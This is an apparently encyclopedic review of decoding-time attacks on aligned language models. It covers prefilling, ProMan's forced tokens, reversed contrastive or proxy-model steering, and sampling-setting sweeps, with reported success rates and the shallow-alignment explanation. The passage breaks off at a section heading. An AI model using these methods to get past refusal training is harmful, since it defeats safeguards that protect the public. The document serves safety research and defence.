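# Decoding-time attacks on aligned language models: changing a model's output without gradients

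## How a language model chooses its next word and who can change the choice

A decoding-time attack is a way of getting a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker changes how the model's predictions are turned into words, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the wording of the request. This is possible because training affects only the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A separate and fairly simple procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

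Anyone who runs a model on their own computer has complete control over how it chooses the next word. This is usual for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users of commercial services have less control, and how much they have depends on the service.

### From scores to words

Language models handle text as tokens, units that may be a whole word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$,

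$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes two properties of this formula. First, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter, and a token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability, which some interfaces report) is its logit shifted by a constant. Second, an exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step. Safety training can therefore make a harmful answer extremely improbable, but it cannot make the answer impossible under the softmax.

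In this simplified example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens continues the sentence "She spread the toast with". The table shows invented logits for those tokens and the resulting probabilities under several decoding settings.

| Next token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 3 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
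| jam | 2 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| honey | 1 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0 | 9.0% |
| gravel | −1 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 6.4% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "butter". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "jam" comes up about one time in four. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits and brings sampling close to greedy decoding, while a high one evens out the probabilities. At temperature 2, "gravel" comes up about one time in sixteen. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out, changing the temperature leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. It affects how often sampling picks less likely tokens, but their ranking by probability stays the same, so "butter" is the most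 likely token at any temperature.

The other two settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the size of the set varies with the model's confidence. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after experiments with OpenAI's GPT-2. Searching for the most probable text produced sentences that repeated in loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a substantial share of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a text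 of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. That token can derail the rest of the text because every later prediction is based on it.

These settings were developed to produce better prose, but they also determine whether an unlikely token can appear at all. The order in which a decoder applies them matters too. Aboulalaâ gives the convention as temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. In the toast example, top-p at 0.95 removes "gravel" at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it keeps "gravel" because the probabilities of the first three tokens add up to only 93.6 percent, below the 0.95 cutoff.

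### Base models, aligned models and refusal

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. In the first, they train a base model only to predict text, using a very large and varied collection of it. In the second, called fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights using far fewer, more carefully chosen examples, so that the model follows instructions but declines harmful ones. The result is an aligned model. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual goal as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also describes a familiar side effect, in which models refuse innocent questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

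*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the change can be. It tested Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023 in base and chat versions. One test, ToxiGen, gives a model a series of hateful statements and checks whether it continues with similar text. The base model with 70 billion parameters produced toxic text 67 percent of the time, compared with zero percent for the chat version.

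A refusal is itself text. Given a harmful request, an aligned model puts high probability on tokens that open an apology or a warning, and the decoder picks them as it would pick any others. Nothing further down the line enforces the choice, unless the provider has added guardrails, separate programs that check the request or the finished answer. (One diagnosis, under the name of shallow alignment, holds that safety training mainly changes those first few tokens.)

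To say how far fine-tuning has moved a model, researchers use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, the toast distribution at temperature 1 has a divergence of about 0.09 from the one at temperature 2, and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.12. Because each term is weighted by $P$, outcomes that are unlikely under $P$ contribute little, so two models can have a small divergence and still differ greatly on rare answers.

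KL divergence also enters into the training. In the formulation that Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, adopt, fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer and $r$ a reward that stands for human preferences; $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. The solution has a simple form:

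$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to one. On this account alignment takes every answer the base model might give and multiplies its probability by a factor, which is small for an answer that people disapprove of but never zero. Real training only approximates the optimum. Still, as Mitchell and colleagues note, one can describe any fine-tuned model in this way by choosing the reward to fit. And if alignment amounts to a set of factors, it is natural to try to estimate the factors from one pair of models and apply them to another.

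### Where the steering methods came from

People first did this to make text less toxic. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained an "expert" model on comments that human raters had found inoffensive and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, they shifted the logits of a third model, GPT-2, by the difference between the two models' logits. When GPT-2 alone generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, at least one was toxic for 52 percent of prompts. With the smallest expert and anti-expert pair, the figure fell to 12 percent.

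Liu and colleagues also showed that the method can steer text in either direction. They trained another pair of helpers, one on positive film reviews and one on negative, and applied them to neutral prompts, for which about half of GPT-2's continuations were positive. Steering toward the positive helper raised the share to 94 percent, and reversing the sign of the correction lowered it to 4 percent. They acknowledged that their main application, removing toxicity, could also be reversed to generate hateful text.

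Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, tried to improve a model's writing without any training. They subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, reasoning that faults such as repetition and drifting off topic are worse in small models, so the difference would favor what the large model does better. Used alone, the difference can also favor very unlikely tokens. In one of their examples, a nonsense token got the highest score, although the large model gave it a probability of about three in a billion, because the small model gave it a far lower one. They therefore kept only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability under the large model. Contrastive decoding has since become a class of methods that choose tokens by comparing their probabilities under two or more models or prompts.

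Mitchell and colleagues developed emulated fine-tuning to study what a model gains from each stage of training. They took the difference between a small chat model and its base version, which they called the "behavior delta", and added it to a large base model. Larger base models mostly improved factual accuracy, while larger fine-tuned models mostly improved helpfulness. They also found that a user could shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model was running, without further training. An attacker wants to make the same adjustment, moving the balance as far from harmlessness as possible.

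Proxy-tuning (Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same arithmetic as a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute. With 7-billion-parameter helper models, it closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version, on average across the benchmarks tested, and cut the base model's rate of toxic responses on ToxiGen from 67 percent to zero. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists several defenses that apply the same idea, comparing a safety-trained model with an unsafe one to make harmful tokens less likely. Swapping the two models in the comparison makes those tokens more likely.

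### What an attacker can reach

Lin and colleagues distinguish white-box models, whose parameters the attacker can access, from black-box models, which the attacker can use only through an interface. This distinction is too coarse for decoding, because interfaces differ in what they return.

Someone with the weights can retrain the model, edit its internal activations, or run any decoding procedure. Steering the output requires much less access. At the next level down, someone can see the full next-token distribution but not the weights, which is enough for proxy-tuning if the models it combines share a vocabulary.

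Some interfaces give less access, reporting log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. In the 2021 experiments, OpenAI's interface gave the top 100 at each step for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues reweighted only those, and the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries still fell from about 52 to 11 percent. By the time of proxy-tuning, the interface gave only five for GPT-3.5 and did not allow users to continue a partial answer. The second restriction was more serious, because steering a whole answer requires picking a token, adding it to the model's reply and requesting the next distribution. Liu and colleagues could therefore steer only one token per question, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

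Prefill is text that the user places at the start of the model's answer and that the model then continues. It is useful even when all probabilities are hidden. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Search*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, describes a procedure that samples several short continuations of a partial answer from a large model, scores them with a small tuned model and its untuned version, keeps the best and repeats. If each continuation runs to the end, this becomes best-of-N sampling, which collects several complete answers, keeps the highest-scoring one and needs only the model's text. Zhou and colleagues used the search to make models more helpful, and it raised a GPT-3.5 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 16.0 to 20.1 percent on a test of instruction following.

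These levels are not strictly ordered. The GPT-3.5 interface reported some log-probabilities but did not allow prefill, and another might do the opposite. Surveys also disagree about how much access decoding methods require. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* counts them among the black-box methods that suit commercial interfaces. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, warn that interventions during decoding often require access to the model's internals. The disagreement mostly disappears once the intervention is specified. A user can change the temperature through a setting that the interface exposes, but needs access to the logits to add them up.

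### What "gradient-free" means, and three families of attack

A gradient measures how a model's output would change with a small change in each weight or input. Computing one requires the model's weights, because the program has to work backward through the network. Decoding-time attacks are gradient-free in that they need no derivatives through the attacked model. They differ from methods such as PPLM, an earlier steering technique that uses a classifier's gradients to alter a model's hidden states while it generates text.

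A gradient-free attack can still rely on an auxiliary model that somebody trained with gradients, as the helper models in DExperts were. That training can take little data and time. Liu and colleagues got a usable pair from about 650 toxic comments and three minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker may also have the target model's weights, since many gradient-free attacks run on downloaded models. These attacks can still require extra computation. Emulated fine-tuning, for example, needs one pass through the large model and two small-model passes for every token.

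Two better-known kinds of attack change the input or the weights instead of the decoding procedure. With an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, the attacker searches for wording that gets past the safety training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the altered copy misbehaves even under ordinary decoding. A decoding-time attack doesn't change the model, so the refusals return if someone restores the usual procedure. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies benign methods in a similar way, with another category for those that edit a model's internal activations. Prefill is a borderline case between decoding-time attacks and prompting. The next-token distribution depends only on the text so far, so the prediction is the same whether a decoder forced the opening words or a user typed them in.

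The attacks fall into three families. Some force chosen tokens into the answer, or block the tokens that refusals tend to begin with, and let the model continue. Others change the temperature, top-k or top-p settings, often sampling many answers, until a harmful one appears. The rest combine the aligned model's next-token probabilities with those of other models, or with its own under a different prompt, to cancel what alignment added. Changing the sampling settings affects how often lower-ranked tokens appear but not the ranking of tokens at a given step, whereas forcing tokens or combining models can put even the lowest-ranked tokens into the answer.

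Researchers usually compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack meets a stated criterion for success. That criterion varies. Lin and colleagues cite some researchers who check the answer for stock refusal phrases and others who have a language model judge it.

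## The view that safety training changes only the first words of an answer

When an aligned model refuses a harmful request, it almost always does so in its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight chat models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a Google Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

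"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes most of the effect of safety training to the stock phrases that open a refusal. Training makes a refusal more likely in the first few tokens but leaves the model's later predictions close to those of the base model. The paper calls this shallow alignment and proposes it as a common reason why several attacks succeed, including forced openings and changed sampling settings. If this is right, an attacker who controls decoding has only a few tokens to get past.

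### A base model with a refusal put in its mouth

Qi and colleagues first checked whether training of this kind could be enough to make a model look safe. They prefilled the answers of the Llama 2 and Gemma base models with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4 percent, as judged by GPT-4. With the most effective of five phrases, the rates fell to 2.1 percent for Llama 2 and 1.0 percent for Gemma. The chat versions, with no phrase added, had rates of zero and 2.1 percent.

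Other phrases had less effect. The weakest left the base models at 16.4 and 14.1 percent, so a short apology doesn't turn a base model into a chat model. The effect is still large, because in ordinary text a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and base models learn this pattern. Safety training that taught only the opening would therefore get most of the benefit of training the whole answer.

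### Measuring the change token by token

That experiment shows that a shortcut exists. To find out whether real chat models take it, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model along the length of a harmful answer. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 wrote a harmful answer $y$ to each HEx-PHI instruction $x$. At each position $k$, they gave both models the instruction and the answer's first $k-1$ tokens, and computed the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next one:

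$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

For both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training changed how the models start an answer far more than how they continue a harmful one.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compared Llama 2 chat models with a copy of one that they had fine-tuned to answer over 95 percent of malicious questions. The divergence again started high and fell, with or without an adversarial prompt. The safe and unsafe models also shared more than half of their ten likeliest tokens, and the overlap grew as the answer went on. The decline in divergence led them to an attack that combines several models. Their comparison measures what harmful fine-tuning changes in a chat model,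 which is not quite the same as what safety training changed, but the two seem to mirror each other. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first tokens changed most, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the divergence for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, which the AAAI conference published in 2026. It fell steeply, from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on, which is still not negligible.

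An aligned model can have a low divergence from its base model at each step of a harmful answer and still usually recover. Suppose that at every step the base model gives a 0.01 percent chance to a token that breaks off and refuses, the aligned model gives it 5 percent, and the two models otherwise agree. The divergence at each step is then only about 0.26, but the aligned model has a 92 percent chance of breaking off within 50 tokens. Testing whether models do recover requires forcing the opening of a harmful answer and letting them continue.

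### Why a forced opening changes the rest

The probability of a whole answer is a product of conditional probabilities. Splitting the answer after its first $k$ tokens gives

$$P(y_{1:n}\mid x) = P(y_{1:k}\mid x)\;P(y_{k+1:n}\mid x, y_{1:k})$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the chance that the model starts to comply. For example, a model might start to comply with a harmful request once in a thousand tries but, having started, continue 90 percent of the time. Under ordinary sampling it would give a harmful answer in about 0.09 percent of cases, which would look excellent in a test. If an attacker supplies the opening, the rate rises to 90 percent.

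With $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ for the forced opening, the model draws its next token from

$$P(y_{k+1}\mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

and every later token from a distribution that also includes the opening among its conditions. The attacker intervenes only at the start, but the effect reaches every later prediction.

Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling chat models with the first tokens of the harmful answers described above. As they prefilled more tokens, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent. They gave a similar explanation for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an optimization program finds and appends to a request. The program usually looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, so the model itself writes the opening that a prefill would have supplied.

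### Forcing some tokens and reversing others

An early attack of this kind was ProMan, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) described in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. The same group presented it at a 2024 computational linguistics conference as *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*. It works on the logits. To make the model produce a token $t$ at a given position, the attacker changes the logit vector $z$ to

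$$z' = z + \delta\, m_t$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for token $t$ and 0 for every other token, and $\delta$ is a large positive number. Raising that one logit gives the token nearly all the probability.

ProMan uses this operation in two ways. At the start of the answer, it forces a short affirmative phrase, which has the same effect as a prefill. At any point after that, if the model is about to produce one of a small set of negative words, ProMan forces a word of opposite meaning instead.

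Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four open-weight models of about 6 or 7 billion parameters, using the 520 malicious requests in the AdvBench set. They measured whether another language model classified each answer as harmful and whether the answer was free of negative words. For comparison, they also ran an attack that only asks the model to begin with an affirmative phrase and another that optimizes a suffix.

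| Model | Asking for an affirmative start: harmful / no negative words | Optimized suffix: harmful / no negative words | ProMan: harmful / no negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87.3% / 28.3% | 76.9% / 73.5% | 91.2% / 92.3% |
| ChatGLM2 | 54.2% / 56.4% | 21.0% / 62.5% | 86.5% / 91.9% |
| Marcoroni | 64.0% / 82.3% | 49.6% / 95.4% | 88.7% / 95.2% |
| Llama-2-LoRA | 23.7% / 80.8% | 40.6% / 94.8% | 68.7% / 90.0% |

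The two criteria can disagree widely. Vicuna often gave harmful content along with a disclaimer, which the word check counted as a failed attack. That check also favors ProMan, which removes negative words by design, so the harmfulness column is the better measure. By that measure, ProMan beat both alternatives on every model, though on Vicuna its lead over simply asking was under four points. The researchers chose these models for their download counts and leaderboard ranks, and the results are weak evidence about models with the strongest safety training, even those from 2023.

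ProMan has a second step because the first, forcing the model to begin with an affirmative phrase, often fails. Zhang and colleagues noted that a model can still reject the request after that phrase. Even with the second step in place, cutting the phrase to its shortest form lowered the harmfulness score from 86.5 to 56.0 percent on ChatGLM2 and from 68.7 to 33.3 percent on Llama-2-LoRA. So even in 2023, some models could still refuse after the first few tokens, which is not what one would expect under a strict reading of shallow alignment.

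### Prefill attacks on recent models

The results described so far concern models from 2023 and 2024. The broadest newer test comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 indisputably harmful requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

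The researchers prepared five versions of each kind of prefill for every request, which gives an attacker 115 tries per request. A try counted as a success only if one grading model labeled the output harmful and a second rated its usefulness to a wrongdoer at 4 or more out of 5. As a baseline, they sent each request 115 times with no prefill. Even without a prefill, the large DeepSeek-R1 model gave a harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests at least once.

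The best single prefill strategy succeeded on 74 percent of requests for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and on over 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Trying every strategy raised the success rate to nearly 100 percent on almost all models. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the best general strategy worked on about 32 percent of requests and trying them all worked on 75 percent. A prefill written for that model succeeded on 54.8 percent, and on 83.8 percent when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short.

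The differences among the strategies bear more directly on shallow alignment than the totals do. Averaged over six representative model configurations, a general expression of willingness to help, as used in early work on prefill, succeeded on 19.6 percent of requests. An opening that referred to the request itself succeeded on 47.1 percent, and the best strategy on 73.7 percent. If a refusal depended only on the first few tokens, almost any agreeable opening should get past it. Recent models evidently often return to a refusal after a bare "yes", but are much less likely to do so when the opening gives them a context to continue.

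Attack success rates were similar at every model size within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and in one line of Qwen reasoning models the larger versions were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues based this comparison on the share of requests for which at least one of 115 tries succeeded. That share was close to its maximum for most models, so moderate differences between sizes might not show. A more cautious conclusion is that size alone doesn't protect a model from a persistent attacker. Zhao and colleagues had taken the greater divergence of their 13-billion-parameter chat model from the unsafe model as a sign of better resistance, but they inferred this from probabilities and didn't test it with prefills.

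A model's training affects its resistance to prefills more than its size does. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) ran three simple prefills on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rate was 22 percent on Gemma, 90 percent on Llama 3.1 and 99 percent on Qwen3. Bach and colleagues found a similar range across four models, from 23 percent on the Llama 2 chat model, the oldest, to 96 percent on Qwen3, with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 between 85 and 91. Safety training is therefore shallower in some models than in others, and it has not steadily deepened from one generation of small models to the next.

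### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write a long chain of working before the final answer, with special tokens marking where the working begins and ends. An attacker can prefill the start of either the working or the final answer.

When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning stage of the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful material typically appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained well-organized instructions or working code, and anyone who runs a model can read all of its output. A test of final answers alone would have recorded many of them as failures. In these cases, the model refuses when it begins the final answer, even after writing a long harmful text in its reasoning. The tendency to refuse has survived the harmful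 context and seems to return at the places where training taught the model to begin an answer.

GPT-OSS behaved differently. Prefilling the reasoning of its 120-billion-parameter version worked on only 25 percent of requests, even with every strategy available. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, the attack worked on at least 99 percent of requests. Keeping the reasoning stage but using a prefill tailored to the model's own style of safety reasoning worked on 92.2 percent. Reasoning gave GPT-OSS a chance to recover from a bad start, but an attacker could usually prevent the recovery by skipping the reasoning or writing the right opening for it.

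In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. Earlier research had found that refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, so they measured how strongly the activations pointed that way. While processing a harmful request, the reasoning models partly resembled ordinary chat models from the same family on this measure. At the first generated token, the signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

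They then forced a single safety-related word at the start of the reasoning. On a set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT, this cut the rate of unsafe answers from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Longer phrases mostly did no better. This repeats the refusal-opening experiment on models that already had some safety training, and confirms that the first token has great influence.

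Most of the reasoning models' answers opened with an agreeable word even when they ended in a refusal, so in these models an agreeable start doesn't determine whether they comply. The size of the drop also did not correspond to how unsafe a model was. On a scale Yang and colleagues devised, it was 189 percent for the Llama model and 20 percent for the Qwen model, which gave more unsafe answers. Part of that mismatch may arise because the Qwen reasoning model was built from a mathematics model, while the chat model it was compared with was not.

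### How training could leave the later words alone

Qi and colleagues attributed the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the examples a model learns from never include that switch. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training signal about what should follow one.

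The formula for the ideal outcome of such training, in which alignment multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, points the same way. Write $p$ for an opening and $s$ for the rest of the answer. The ideal model continues the opening according to

$$\pi^*(s\mid x,p)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(s\mid x,p)\,e^{\,r(x,\,ps)/\beta}$$

If the reward $r$ is equally low for everything that begins with $p$, the exponential is the same for every continuation and cancels out, leaving the base model's distribution over continuations. Even perfect training would then be shallow in this sense, unless the reward favored answers that start badly but recover.

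Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offered a further reason, which applies even to the text of the refusals that the model does see. A language model tends to continue in the direction the text has already taken. They called this autoregressive consistency, and defined it as the base model's giving a probability above $1-\epsilon$ to the correct next token at every position after some point $t_c$. Training changes such tokens very little. For the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is

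$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big(-\log P(v)\big) = P(v) - 1$$

If the base model gives the first refusal token a 1 percent chance, that token produces a gradient of size 0.99, while a later token with a 99 percent chance produces one of size 0.01. From this, Lyu and colleagues proved that training mainly changes the early tokens and leaves the predictions after $t_c$ close to the base model's, provided that the training steps are small enough and there are some bounds on how sharply the network responds to them.

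The proof requires probabilities close to one, but Lyu and colleagues measured much lower values. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, the average probability of the correct token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. The average gradient at that level is also 0.5, about half of what a very surprising first token produces, so later tokens still have a substantial gradient. Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that the data support only a soft version of their assumption. The mechanism probably explains part of the shallowness, but the lack of examples in which a model recovers looks like the more important cause.

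In a third account, Bach and colleagues argue that training on whole sequences favors early positions because early tokens affect every later prediction, while later tokens contribute mostly to their own. They called the result incomplete learning and looked for signs of it in tokens that the base model still rates higher than the aligned model does. They counted about 45 of these at the first positions of harmful answers and 35 from the fifteenth token on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless answers. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, which weakens the link with safety because such tokens are not obviously a sign that harmful behavior remains. The researchers also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may reflect the change of version.

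In their next experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference, at every step. For the Llama 3.1 chat model, the success of four-token prefills fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by at most two points. The correction exaggerates the difference between the aligned model and the base model, so it would have had no effect if the two made identical predictions after the opening. Safety training had evidently changed the later predictions in a useful direction, but too weakly to decide the outcome without the correction. However, because only four tokens were prefilled, the correction began at the fifth, which is still early in an answer.

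### What happens in the middle of an answer

Longer prefills test the later positions directly. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, fed pieces of them to other models as prefill, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, 25 tokens were enough to bring the refusal rates of a range of open-weight models, GPT-OSS among them, from nearly 100 percent to below 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025 that they considered deeply aligned, held out longer but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. (Anthropic stopped accepting prefill with Claude 4.6, as Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro reported in 2026.)

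The same experiments also showed that the models still represented the harm internally, which complicates what at first looks like the strongest confirmation of shallow alignment. A chat model's input contains special tokens that mark the start of its turn. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted those tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer, well-aligned models usually broke off and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 resumed refusing over 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy.

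The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that safety training put the information there, since a base model presumably also represents what a text is about. The restored refusals are better evidence, and they match how reasoning models refuse at the start of a new stage. Both suggest that the models connect harm with refusal mainly at the point where an answer normally begins. If so, the models still recognize harm later in an answer but are less likely to refuse there.

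Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model that had already spent many tokens refusing was safe, as it should be if only position mattered. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75 percent of the time on both the Llama 2 chat model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In a Llama 2 chat model that they had trained further on ordinary refusals, the preceding refusal made no measurable difference. Inserting 25 harmful tokens in the middle of a refusal worked on 76.6 percent of requests, compared with 75.3 percent for the same number at the start. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8 and 84.3 percent.

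Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, similarly concluded that short insertions at any step can change whether the rest of the answer is safe, so weakness at the opening is a special case of a broader weakness. They also found that the strength of the refusal signal in a model's activations does not predict how well the model withstands an insertion, which is a reason to be cautious about internal measurements like those of Yang and colleagues.

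Both papers present their findings as going beyond shallow alignment, but the findings agree with its central claim. If safety training leaves the later predictions near the base model's, an insertion at the sixtieth token should work about as well as one at the first. The findings do rule out the idea that a safe opening protects everything after it, since a refusal keeps a base model safe only as long as nothing interrupts it. When Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, a remedy that Qi and colleagues had proposed, 25-token prefills succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, but insertions of the same length succeeded 18.4 percent of the time.

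The pattern also depends on how developers train a model. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes shallow alignment as the known condition of current models, but reports on a model trained to write a short assessment of the request and a decision before replying. That model diverged from the base model mostly in the assessment and decision rather than in a refusal phrase. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe.

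## The view that models were tested under too few sampling settings

A prefill attack supplies the opening of a harmful answer, but random sampling can also produce such an opening by chance. A model may therefore comply if someone repeats a request often enough, and changing the sampling settings may reduce the number of attempts needed. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) turned this into an attack called generation exploitation.

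They blamed testing more than training, arguing that developers had measured safety under only one default way of generating text. People who download a model choose their own settings, so the results didn't apply to the model in use.

### The generation exploitation attack

Huang and colleagues sent harmful requests, without rewording them, to 11 open-weight models. They used 49 decoding strategies, varying temperature, top-k or top-p, both with and without a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction placed before the user's request). The requests came from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a new set of 100. For each request, an automatic scorer picked the worst answer, and the attack succeeded if a similar classifier judged that answer misaligned.

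The success rate was over 95 percent, with about a thirtieth of the compute needed by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the leading gradient-based attack, which optimizes a suffix added to the request. However, human raters found harmful instructions in just over half of the misaligned outputs, so the rate of answers that would help a wrongdoer was probably closer to 50 percent than to 95.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the attack independently on five open-weight models with 160 questions and 50 settings. GPT-4 judged the answers.

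| Model | One answer per question | At least one success in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% |

The attack added more than 40 points on the three older models but only 11 and 5 on the two newer ones. Some of the questions were hardly harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so the rates for single answers are less alarming than they look. The attack took 341 minutes on average, about a sixth of the time for GCG. This is a smaller advantage than Huang and colleagues reported, though running time and compute are different measures.

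### Many tries and better odds

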